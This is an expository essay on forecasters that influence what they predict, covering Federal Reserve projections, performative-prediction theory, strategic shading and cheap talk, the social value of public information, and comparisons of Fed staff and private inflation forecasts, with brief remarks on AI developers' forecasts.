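# When institutions forecast outcomes they also influence, from the Federal Reserve to AI labs

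## How a published forecast can change its own result

Some forecasters can influence the outcome they forecast. A meteorologist's prediction of where a hurricane will come ashore doesn't change the storm's path. But officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publish predictions of inflation and also set the interest rate that is their main tool for controlling it. On one afternoon in September 2026, they raised that rate by a quarter point and released new inflation projections. Similarly, the companies that train the most advanced AI models predict how capable or dangerous AI will become while they are building it.

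A central bank can influence inflation through interest rates and through what it says publicly. When the Fed raises rates, loans cost more, households and firms borrow and spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Public statements can affect inflation because people set prices and wages based on what they expect. A firm that sets its prices once a year has to guess what its suppliers and competitors will charge by the end of that year, and a union bargaining over pay has to guess the cost of living. If both base their guesses on the central bank's forecast, the forecast affects prices and wages without any change in interest rates. Paul (2019), in *Does the Fed Know More about the Economy?*, describes the release of Fed officials' long-run views as a tool for influencing expectations and the economy's path.

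How much a forecast can change its own result depends on what is being forecast as well as on who makes the forecast. A meteorologist's forecast cannot change where a hurricane lands, but it can change how many people the hurricane kills, because people who believe the forecast leave. Publishing a prediction of the death toll can therefore change the toll.

### Forecasts that fulfill or defeat themselves

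A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it. The standard example is a bank run. A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest. Suppose a respected analyst predicts that a healthy bank will fail within the month. Depositors rush to withdraw, the cash runs out, the bank has to sell its loans quickly for less than they are worth, and the losses cause it to fail. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a run on a fictional bank.

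A self-defeating forecast fails because people believe it. For example, a highway agency warns that a road will jam on Friday evening, so drivers leave early or go another way, and the road stays clear.

Comparing predictions with results is misleading when the forecast affects the result. The bank analyst would get a perfect score but may have known nothing about the bank. The highway agency would score zero, even though it may have been exactly right about the traffic that would have built up if it hadn't published its forecast. In most real cases, the effect is a matter of degree. Economists represent it in a formal model with the pass-through, which is how far the outcome moves when the published forecast moves by one unit.

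With a central bank, even the direction of a forecast's effect can be uncertain, because it depends partly on how people interpret the forecast. Suppose the bank warns that inflation is heading for 4 percent. Some listeners will treat this as news about the economy and raise their prices, which pushes inflation up. Others will conclude that the bank is about to raise interest rates and expect inflation to fall. Granziera, Larsen and colleagues note in a working paper for Norway's central bank that discussing a possible outcome can reinforce the public's expectation of it, even though central bankers usually mean to signal that they will act against it.

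### Four statements that can look alike

The sentence "inflation will be 2.3 percent next year" could mean any of four things, depending on the speaker. If inflation turned out to be 3 percent, that would count differently against each meaning.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker means | What 3 percent inflation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | This is the likeliest outcome, allowing for whatever the central bank will probably do | The forecast was wrong |
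| Conditional forecast | This will happen if interest rates follow a stated path | Nothing, until someone checks whether rates followed that path |
| Target | This is the outcome we are trying to bring about | Policy fell short; the speaker may have expected 3 percent all along |
| Commitment | We will raise rates as far as it takes to get there, even if we would later rather not | A broken promise, but only if the speaker held back |

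In their September projections, Fed officials put 2027 inflation at 2.3 percent (Irwin 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). That figure is not an unconditional forecast, because each official projects what would happen under the interest-rate policy that he or she considers appropriate, as former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke explained in a 2016 Brookings commentary, *Federal Reserve economic projections*. For example, an official who thinks her colleagues are keeping rates too low may expect rates to stay low and inflation to overshoot the target. But the Fed's instructions have her submit the higher rates she would choose, along with an inflation figure closer to target. A reader who mistakes her projection for a prediction will think she is more optimistic about inflation than she is.

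So the 2.3 percent inflation forecast depends on an assumption about interest rates, and that assumption is hard to identify. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the median official expected the Fed's interest rate to be 4.1 percent at the end of both 2026 and 2027. But the Fed takes the median of each variable separately and does not attach names, so the two medians may not mean "2.3 percent inflation if rates stay near 4.1 percent." The official with the median inflation forecast may have a rate forecast far from the median, and possibly nobody on the committee expects that pair of numbers.

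Outside economists arrived at almost the same figure for 2027. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast was 2.3 percent for the overall price index that the Fed targets and 2.4 percent for the core index, which leaves out food and energy. These economists were predicting what would happen, including what the Fed would do. If the Fed cut rates sharply next spring and inflation hit 3 percent, the outside economists would have been wrong, but the officials could fairly reply that their own projection had not been tested.

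Projections can also convey a target. The Fed adopted a formal 2 percent inflation target only in 2012, but Bernanke writes that it had communicated the number through its projections for several years before that. Virtually every official projected 2 percent inflation in the long run, and since each assumed the policy he or she thought right, outsiders could infer the committee's goal. The published table still has a "longer run" column, and according to the Federal Reserve's *FAQs*, the inflation figure there is the rate the committee judges most consistent with its legal mandate. The inflation row therefore includes both a conditional forecast for next year and a target.

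Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, divided central bankers' statements about future policy into "Delphic" forecasts and "Odyssean" commitments. The blog Money and Banking explains that the names refer to the oracle at Delphi, who made prophecies but no promises, and to Odysseus, who tied himself to his ship's mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Under the paper's strict test, guidance is Odyssean only if the committee promises to depart from its usual way of setting rates, which means that it will at some point be tempted to break its promise. If the committee announces only what it would have done anyway, it is forecasting its own behavior.

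Federal Reserve officials' interest-rate projections fall far short of that standard. In late 2015 many officials projected four rate increases for 2016. By November 2016 the committee had made none, but the projections were not a promise to raise rates.

Other statements are harder to classify. "This Committee will deliver price stability," the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, told reporters in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The sentence is worded as a commitment, but it gives no date or interest rate, and Irwin reports that Warsh declined at the same press conference to "prejudge any future decisions." By the test that Campbell and colleagues use, it looks more like a forceful restatement of a target than a promise that limits the Fed's later decisions, though investors may well have heard it differently.

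### Who makes the Fed's forecasts, and when they come out

The Fed regularly produces two sets of forecasts, each made by different people. Economists at the Board of Governors, its headquarters in Washington, prepare the staff forecast before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates and meets eight times a year. The document was called the Greenbook until 2010, when the Fed merged it with a companion volume on policy alternatives to make the Tealbook, according to Time. Paul notes that the staff forecast forms the basis of the committee's discussion of interest rates. This forecast is also conditional, since the staff start from an assumption about monetary policy.

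The public has to wait five years to read the Fed staff's forecasts in the Tealbook. The files were originally labeled "Restricted FR," according to the Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors*. The Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* describes a collection that runs from January 1966 to December 2020. Inflation went above the Fed's target in 2021 and has stayed there, so outsiders can look up what the staff expected just before the surge but not how they revised their numbers once it began. A little of the staff's thinking comes out sooner, in the minutes that the committee releases three weeks after each meeting. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, for instance, include a staff estimate that prices rose 3.8 percent over the 12 months to August.

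The Federal Reserve's seven governors and 12 regional Reserve Bank presidents submit economic projections in March, June, September and December. All 19 take part when every seat is filled, though only 12 vote on interest rates at any one meeting. Each official projects economic growth, unemployment, overall inflation and core inflation, and since January 2012 each has also given the interest rate they consider appropriate. The forms are due on the Friday before the meeting, and officials may revise them until the morning of its second day. Shortly after the meeting ends that day, the Fed publishes medians and ranges in the Summary of Economic Projections, along with the "dot plot," a chart in which each dot shows one official's view of where the interest rate should be.

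Officials write down the single outcome they think most likely, so their figures may not reflect a serious but less likely danger. They also see the staff forecast first, and Bernanke says it tends to influence them, so the public projections probably reflect some of that confidential forecast. Participation is voluntary in practice. Warsh submitted no projections in June 2026, leaving 18 submissions, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). He launched a review of the Fed's communications the same day, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*.

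For comparison, researchers use private forecasts, the average or median of a panel of outside economists. One of the two main panels, Blue Chip Economic Indicators, is a monthly survey of professional forecasters at various institutions, several of them active in financial markets. The other, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, is quarterly. The Philadelphia Fed runs it, but the respondents are outsiders from banks, insurers, consultancies and universities. Thirty-two of them took part in the third quarter of 2026. They also give probabilities, which Fed officials do not publish. On average, they put the chance that the economy would shrink that quarter at 13.3 percent, down from 25.1 percent in the previous survey. Results are published promptly, and *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) summarized the November results as continued growth with a low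 probability of a downturn.

None of these panelists can do much about inflation alone, so their forecasts are a reasonable benchmark for those of the Fed, which can. But the Fed still influences their forecasts, because panelists read its statements and part of their job is to guess its next move.

### What AI developers publish, and what they control

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish predictions much less formally, with no common schedule or questionnaire. In essays and interviews, their executives give dates for AI that matches human experts. The companies also set goals that are easily read as forecasts, such as OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026. Their predictions about risk appear in safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards the company plans to add before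 then. They also appear in the reports that accompany new models, and executives occasionally guess at the odds of catastrophe. The companies can influence both capability and risk. They decide how many researchers and how much computing power go into making models more capable and into making them safe. They choose when to release a model, to whom and with what restrictions, and they lobby governments over the laws that will bind them and their rivals. No single company controls AI the way the Fed controls its interest rate, since competitors can continue when one firm slows down. A developer can therefore do more to affect the outcome of predictions about its own models than of predictions about the field.

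### Accuracy, shading and influence

Three questions apply to both the Fed and AI developers. The first is whether they forecast better than outsiders. They might, because they can have an information advantage, meaning knowledge that would improve outsiders' forecasts if outsiders had it. The second is whether they publish what they expect. An institution that cares about the outcome has a reason for shading, which means publishing a forecast that differs from its real expectation in order to affect what other people do. The third is whether the published forecast changes the result.

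If firms set their prices by the Fed's published forecast, the Fed will look like a good forecaster even if it knows no more than they do. If an institution shades its forecasts, its public record will be a poor guide to how much its experts know. The Fed releases its staff forecast after five years, and this delay gives researchers a partial way around both problems. The staff write for the committee and not for the public, and firms can't set their prices by a forecast they haven't seen. The forecast can still affect the economy through the committee members, who read it before they vote on interest rates. AI developers have no comparable archive of internal forecasts.

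## What theory predicts about a forecaster with a stake in the outcome

Suppose a central bank forecasts next year's inflation, and some firms set their prices by the number it publishes. Call the published forecast f. Call x the inflation rate that would follow if the bank published nothing, and β (beta) the pass-through, in points of inflation per point of forecast. Inflation then comes out at

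y = x + βf + noise

The noise stands for unpredictable surprises that average zero. β is zero for a meteorologist forecasting a storm's path, large and positive for the analyst who sets off a bank run, and negative for the highway agency that warns of a traffic jam.

Take x = 2.4 and β = 0.2. If the bank publishes 2.4, the forecast itself adds 0.48 points and inflation averages 2.88. If the bank allows for that and publishes 2.88, inflation averages 2.98. Each correction is a fifth the size of the one before, and they end at 3.0, because a forecast of 3.0 adds 0.6 to the original 2.4. So 3.0 is the self-consistent forecast. A quicker way to find it is to set the outcome equal to the forecast, f = x + βf, and solve:

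f = x/(1 − β)

A bank that publishes this number expects it to come true, so in this model it is the honest forecast. The formula fails at β = 1, because inflation then exceeds the forecast by x whatever the bank publishes.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast with enough authority would change the behavior it described. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where voters may rally to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023)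 explain in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all found that at least one correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

A forecast of a candidate's share of the vote can be accurate even if publishing it changes the vote, as long as small changes in the forecast don't make the result jump. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast of 0 percent produces a vote of 0 or more, so the curve of results starts on or above the diagonal. A forecast of 100 percent produces a vote of 100 or less, so the curve ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For example, suppose a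 candidate would get 52 percent if nobody published a poll, but sympathy for her opponent costs her a quarter of a point for each point by which a forecast puts her above 50. A forecast of 52 would be slightly too high, because she would get 51.5, but a forecast of 51.6 would be right.

(Real voters may lean the other way. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a survey experiment, found evidence of a bandwagon effect and none of an underdog effect, which would make β positive for election forecasts.)

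According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on this result in 1961 when he proposed rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are consistent with the economy those forecasts help to produce. Modigliani and Simon both disliked the theory.

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. The analyst whose warning brings down a healthy bank would also have been right if she had predicted that it would survive. If she has a stake in the bank, she can bring about the outcome she prefers by forecasting it, without hurting her reputation as a forecaster.

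The assumption of a smooth response is also open to doubt, and some critics think social behavior violates it so often that the theorem rarely applies. For example, schools may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the student. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example where every fixed forecast is wrong by one percentage point. The event's true chance is one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below if the forecast is higher. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and a number just above it will be right on average. Perdomo proves that randomizing in this way can always achieve this accuracy, however abruptly the response changes.

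Three decades later, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still held that a correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases, at least in principle. But in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan modeled a whole market economy and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

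### Forecasts that learn from their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem to machine learning, whose standard theory assumes that predictions don't affect the outcomes they predict. In one of their examples, a bank's software rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When data change like this, engineers usually retrain the model on newer data, which is the same process of repeated correction that moved the inflation forecast from 2.4 to 2.88 to 2.98. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the predictions affect the data weakly enough, and that it may never settle otherwise.

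In the inflation model, the corrections settle if β is between −1 and 1, but they can take a long time. With x = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the self-consistent forecast is again 3.0. A bank that first published 0.3 would have reached only 2.06 after ten corrections.

The self-consistent forecast isn't always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the published forecast. For example, if a forecast of 50 percent makes the chance of heads 70 percent, and each point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance, then a forecast of 75 percent is self-consistent. Yet a forecast of 83 percent has a lower mean squared error, even though the true chance is then only 77 percent, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. So a forecaster who wants only a good score,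 and doesn't care whether heads or tails comes up, has a reason to exaggerate.

A forecaster can reduce its error by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering" and use "learning" for fitting the world as it stands. In the inflation model, the noise is the same size whatever the bank publishes, so steering wouldn't make its forecasts more accurate. If the bank shades its forecast, it does so because it cares what inflation turns out to be.

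A good record also doesn't show how much influence the forecaster has. With x = 2.4 and β = 0.2, the honest forecast is 3.0 and inflation averages 3.0. With x = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the forecast and the average are the same. Without the bank's forecast, inflation would have averaged 2.4 percent in the first economy and 0.3 percent in the second, but someone who has only the forecasts and the results can't tell the two apart. As Perdomo points out, a forecaster can shape the data so thoroughly that they look as if the forecasts had no effect on them.

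Researchers can estimate β if forecasts sometimes vary for reasons unrelated to x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that randomizing predictions is enough to make this possible, while using a smooth, fixed rule to turn data into predictions does not guarantee it. Since no central bank is likely to publish random inflation forecasts, economists have to look for accidental variation in forecasts that is unrelated to x.

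### A forecaster who wants a particular outcome

So far the bank has wanted only to forecast accurately. But forecasters often want their predictions to change the outcome. A doctor, for example, may estimate a patient's risk of heart disease in the hope that treatment will prove the estimate too high. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the machine-learning literature, treats accuracy and influence as separate goals. A central bank has both, because it wants inflation near its target, T, and doesn't want to be embarrassed by an inaccurate forecast.

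One way to write this down is to suppose that the bank picks f to make the average of the following as small as possible:

(y − f)² + λ(y − T)²

The first term penalizes forecast errors and the second, weighted by λ (lambda), penalizes missing the target. At λ = 0 the bank cares only about accuracy, and at λ = 1 a one-point miss of the target counts as much as a one-point forecast error. Squaring makes large misses count much more than small ones.

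The noise adds the same amount to the average whatever the bank publishes, so it drops out of the choice. Replacing y with x + βf leaves

[x − (1 − β)f]² + λ[x + βf − T]²

At the lowest point of this curve its slope with respect to f is zero:

−2(1 − β)[x − (1 − β)f] + 2λβ[x + βf − T] = 0

Dividing by 2 and gathering the terms in f on one side gives

[(1 − β)² + λβ²] f = (1 − β)x + λβ(T − x)

and therefore

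f = [(1 − β)x + λβ(T − x)] / [(1 − β)² + λβ²]

If λ is zero, this reduces to the honest forecast, x/(1 − β). If β is zero, it reduces to x, because a forecaster with no influence gains nothing by shading. The formula is easier to read when rearranged to show the amount of shading:

f − honest forecast = λβ(T − honest forecast) / [(1 − β)² + λβ²]

When β is positive, the bank shifts its published number from its honest forecast toward the target, and the shift is larger when the honest forecast is further from the target.

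If the bank's target is 2 and λ = 1, we can compare the two economies in which the honest forecast is 3.0.

| | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation with no forecast (x) | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Pass-through (β) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Honest forecast | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Published forecast | 2.71 | 1.90 |
| Average outcome | 2.94 | 2.01 |
| Forecast error | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Reduction in inflation due to shading | 0.06 | 0.99 |

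(The table rounds exact values, which is why 2.94 minus 2.71 doesn't quite give 0.24.)

The bank with strong influence shades its forecast almost four times as much as the bank with weak influence, yet its forecast error is less than half as large. This is because the error equals (1 − β) times the shading. When β is 0.9, the outcome moves nine-tenths as far as the forecast does, so only a tenth of the shading becomes error. Accuracy tests are therefore worst at detecting shading when influence is strongest.

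Noise makes detection even harder. Suppose surprises move inflation with a standard deviation of half a point, and the situation stays the same from one forecast to the next. An outsider would need about 18 forecasts before the weak-influence bank's average error was two standard errors from zero. For the strong-influence bank, the outsider would need about 83, which would take more than two decades at four forecasts a year.

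It is debatable whether the bank with strong influence has deceived anyone. It published 1.90 and expected 2.01, so a firm that relied on the forecast was barely misled about inflation. But the firm couldn't learn that a forecast of 3.0 would also have come true. With β that high, publishing a forecast is close to choosing a target, and a sensible public might be glad that the bank chose 1.90.

Between these two cases, when λ = (1 − β)/β (for example, β = 0.5 and λ = 1), the formula gives f = T for every value of x. The bank always predicts that it will hit its target, so its forecast contains no information about the economy. If an institution's forecasts always return to its goal, it could believe in its policy or it could be in this position, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

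If β is negative, the forecaster shades in the opposite direction. Let x = 4.5 and β = −0.5, so that a warning prompts people to hold back and the honest forecast is again 3.0. With the same target and weight, the bank publishes 3.2 and the outcome is 2.9. A forecaster who wants a lower number therefore exaggerates upward, and the outcome is lower than the forecast. An AI developer that warned of a danger to get people to guard against it would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

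### Listeners who know the motive

The formula assumes that firms believe the published number. But a firm that knew T, λ and β could work backward from 2.71 to 3.0. If every firm did that, 2.71 would have the effect that 3.0 had before, and the bank would need to publish a lower number to get the result it wanted, which firms would then correct for too.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this can end when talk costs nothing and listeners can't check it, a situation that economists call cheap talk. The better-informed party ends up reporting only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

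Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, explains the logic with a bank regulator. The regulator privately prefers that banks take some level of risk from 0 to 1, and the banks want to take slightly more. If the regulator announces its exact preference, the banks will slightly exceed it. The regulator can understate its preference to compensate, but the banks will expect this and add more, and so on until exact announcements are worthless.

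The regulator can credibly announce only "low," "medium" or "high." If the banks' extra appetite for risk is 1/24, these categories run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 5/6 and from 5/6 to 1. A regulator that prefers 0.6 would like the banks to think it prefers a slightly lower number, but the only lower message is "low," and the banks would respond by choosing about 0.29. If it truthfully announces "medium," they choose about 0.71, which is closer to 0.6. The regulator tells the truth because the categories are too coarse for a small lie, and a large one would move the banks further from the level it prefers.

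How much listeners can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests are from their own. In Haubrich's example, announcements with three categories stop being credible once the gap between what the two sides want reaches 1/12, and by the same arithmetic no announcement conveys anything once it reaches 1/4. Even when interests are close, there is always a "babbling equilibrium," in which listeners ignore every message and the speaker has no reason to prefer one over another.

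*Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein 1989) applies the theory to monetary policy. The Fed would like to manipulate what people expect and may later want to depart from the policy it has led them to expect. It therefore can't credibly announce its exact goals, but it can credibly announce ranges.

That prediction fits poorly with the Summary of Economic Projections, in which Fed officials forecast inflation to a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps the Fed's interests are closer to the public's than Stein supposed, or perhaps forecasts aren't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one extreme and verifiable claims at the other. An inflation forecast falls somewhere in between, because anyone can compare it with the official figures a year later, and this limits what a forecaster who cares about the comparison can say.

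The theory also has a weakness, which Haubrich takes from a 1994 critique by the economist John Conlon. If the regulator announces a range slightly lower than the usual "medium," and the banks take it at face value and adjust a little, small lies become possible again and the arrangement fails. It survives only if an unfamiliar announcement makes listeners change their beliefs sharply. This makes credible vagueness hard to combine with the 1954 theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, which requires the public to respond smoothly rather than in jumps.

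Reputation can also limit shading. A forecaster who will be making forecasts for years has more to lose from a visible error, which in the model means a smaller λ. But reputation has the least effect when the forecaster's influence is strong, which is also when shading is largest. When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the bank with weak influence shades by 0.08 points instead of 0.29, while the bank with strong influence shades by 1.06 instead of 1.10. The strong bank's shading produces so little error that a reputation for accuracy hardly restrains it. A reputation for candor might, but only if outsiders can detect shading by some means other than forecast errors.

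*Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025) studies a different kind of reputation, the public's impression of how sure the central bank is of its own forecasts. In the model, this impression differs from the bank's real confidence, and the bank responds by being deliberately imprecise. It speaks more precisely when it is more confident, and less precisely when the public already thinks it is confident. Gati and Handlan compared the model with the text of internal Fed documents and newspapers and found a broadly similar pattern, though the Fed adjusted less to its reputation than the model predicts. This is a reason to be cautious about treating vague language as a sign of shading, since honest uncertainty can also produce it.

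### People who give a public forecast too much weight

Even an honest forecast can have more influence than its quality justifies. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents a model based on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose. Each person in the model wants to act in line with both the true state of the economy and what everyone else does. Each has a private signal, such as a firm's own orders, and everyone sees the same public signal, such as a central bank's forecast.

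The public signal is evidence about both the economy and what other people will do, so everyone relies on it more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose the public and private signals are equally precise, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. A person who cared only about the economy would give each signal a weight of 50 percent. If matching other people makes up three-quarters of the motive, the weight on the public signal rises to 80 percent. Each person is acting rationally, but errors in the forecast have more effect on everyone's decisions, and private information has less.

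Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can therefore leave society worse off. If people still put a three-quarters weight on matching others, and harm is measured by how far their actions end up from what the economy calls for, the harm is 1.0 with no public signal. It rises to 1.33 when the public signal is an eighth as precise as the private ones, falls back to 1.0 when it is half as precise, and reaches 0.68 when they are equally precise.

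Many readers took this as an argument for central bank secrecy. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that it was closer to an argument for openness. In this model, a more precise public forecast does harm only when people care more about matching one another than about the economy, and when the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. Central banks spend far more than any individual firm on collecting and analyzing data, so he thought it very unlikely that their forecasts were so much worse. He also cited earlier research in which the Fed's forecasts beat private ones. His case therefore depends partly on the size of the Fed's information advantage.

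Morris, Shin and Tong replied that they accepted Svensson's conclusions but questioned the assumption that the errors in public and private signals are unrelated. If a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold, the central bank may share it. In their example, the bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the same error as people's private signals, or a cruder estimate with an independent error. When the bank's two sources are equally noisy, the cruder estimate does less harm (0.35 against 0.39 on a similar scale). Svensson countered that a bank could reduce the shared error by averaging many private signals, which would make publishing the best estimate the better choice. His assumption seems more natural if the bank surveys many firms, though averaging won't remove a mistake that all of them make.

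Morris and colleagues also worried that a bank that succeeds in shaping expectations will look to markets for information and see "merely its own reflection." In the inflation model, this is the problem of finding x when all the data already include βf. A related concern is that people may stop gathering their own information when they can rely on the Fed's.

Later models have mostly favored openness. Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz (2006), in *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?*, pointed out that a central bank reveals something about its view whenever it sets an interest rate. Once they accounted for this, full transparency was often best.

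The beauty contest matters here mainly because it helps explain the size of β. Morgenstern had already seen that a forecast's effect depends on the forecaster's authority and reach, and that one dominant forecast moves people more than several competing ones. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found more generally that people respond more to public information when each gains by acting as the others do. Firms that compete on price are often in that situation, so a central bank's forecast may have a large effect even when it contains little that is new to them.

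Some evidence suggests that precision adds to the effect. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) summarizes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 through 2025, in which markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. But a strong reaction isn't necessarily an overreaction, and the study covered guidance about interest rates rather than inflation forecasts.

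### How shading would show

One sign of shading is a forecast error whose direction outsiders can predict. If β is between 0 and 1, the bank publishes too low a forecast when its honest forecast is above the target, and inflation tends to exceed the published number. When the honest forecast is below the target, the reverse happens. These errors may cancel over time, so an average error near zero doesn't rule out shading. A better test is whether the errors change direction with the state of the economy.

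The published forecast is a poor measure of that state, because the bank with strong influence published 1.90, below its target, when its honest forecast was well above target. Private forecasts are more useful. Predictable errors can also have innocent causes. A forecaster may be slow to notice that the economy has changed. And because Fed officials project the single most likely outcome, lopsided risks will make them miss in one direction more often than the other.

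The gap between an institution's public and private forecasts is more direct evidence of shading than its forecast error is. In the model the gap can also be much larger, at 1.10 points against 0.11 for the bank with strong influence. But its size depends on what the private forecast assumes. If the bank's economists write down what they expect given that the bank will publish 1.90, they will write 2.01, and the gap will look trivial. If they write down the forecast the bank could honestly have published, they will write 3.0. If they assume that the bank publishes nothing, they will write 0.3, and the bank will seem to have shaded its forecast upward. Comparing the Fed's internal and public forecasts therefore requires knowing what each assumes, including about interest rates.

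Forecasts that change with the audience are easier to check because the check doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A finance minister who tells foreign lenders that the economy will grow 3 percent, and tells a union asking for higher wages that it will grow 1 percent, can't expect both. The two forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same period, define growth the same way and were made at about the same time. A forecaster who slants the forecast equally for every audience will also pass this test, so matching forecasts are weaker evidence of honesty than conflicting ones are of slanting.

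## Do Federal Reserve staff forecasts beat private ones?

Until about 1990, the Fed's staff forecast inflation much better than private economists did. Their lead then shrank, and in the years before the pandemic it was small or had disappeared, depending on the price index and the test. Researchers disagree about whether the staff ever had much of a lead in forecasting economic growth.

The forecasts are hard to compare fairly. The staff and the private panels finish theirs at different times, so one side has usually seen data that the other hasn't. Researchers also have to choose which official figure to treat as the outcome, because the government revises its estimates of output and of the GDP deflator, a price index covering everything the economy produces.

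### Two ways to compare forecasts

The simpler test compares forecasters' mean squared errors, where lower is better. A forecaster who misses by 1 point one year and 2 points the next has a mean squared error of (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5.

But a forecaster can lose that comparison and still know something that the winner doesn't. Economists therefore also ask how much weight someone who had both forecasts should give to each. They take past forecasts and results and find the values of a, b and c that make this equation fit best:

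inflation = a + b × private forecast + c × staff forecast + error

If b is 0 and c is 1, a reader should use the staff forecast and ignore the private one, and economists say that the staff forecast "encompasses" the private one. As Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang explain in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (2022), this suggests that the staff have all the useful information private forecasters have, and more. If b and c are both well above zero, each forecast contains useful information the other lacks.

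A large weight doesn't have to mean a large lead in accuracy. If neither forecast is biased and the weights add up to 1, the best weight on the staff forecast is

(P − C) / (S + P − 2C)

Here S and P are the mean squared errors of the staff and private forecasts, and C is the average product of their errors, which is large when both tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose S is 1.0 and P is 1.2. If the errors are unrelated, C is zero and the staff forecast gets a weight of 0.55. But forecasters read the same statistics and are surprised by the same oil shocks. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the weight on the staff forecast rises to 0.94, although the staff are no more accurate. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, warn against reading the weights as a measure of accuracy, both for this reason and because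 bias in either forecast can distort them.

### The staff's lead before the 1990s

In the best-known comparison, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina and David Romer concluded that the Fed had considerable information about inflation that commercial forecasters lacked. The figures below come from the working paper that preceded it, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996).

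The Romers compared staff forecasts of the GDP deflator from November 1965 to December 1991 with forecasts from Blue Chip, which began in 1980, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, and a commercial firm, Data Resources, Inc. (DRI), whose forecasts they had from 1970. Their main regression is the one above, with the two weights required to add up to 1. It measures how much of the gap between the staff and private forecasts turned out to be private forecast error. For example, if private forecasters predict 4 percent, the staff predict 5 percent and inflation in such cases averages 4.5 percent, the staff forecast gets a weight of 0.5.

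| Quarters ahead | Weight on staff against Blue Chip | Against DRI | Against the Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

A weight above 1 means that inflation tended to differ from the private forecast by more than the staff had predicted. For forecasts two or more quarters ahead, anyone who had both would have done best to ignore the private one.

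The result held up under several checks. In the early 1980s the Fed under Paul Volcker brought inflation down sharply, and the staff predicted the fall while private forecasters didn't. When the Romers left out October 1979 to December 1984, the weight on the staff forecast stayed around 1. Using the previous month's staff forecast, which put the staff at a disadvantage, also made little difference. The Romers then supposed that someone had two or three private forecasts to combine with the staff's. In that case the staff forecast added nothing for the current quarter, but it still got a weight of about 0.7 for the next quarter and close to 1 after that.

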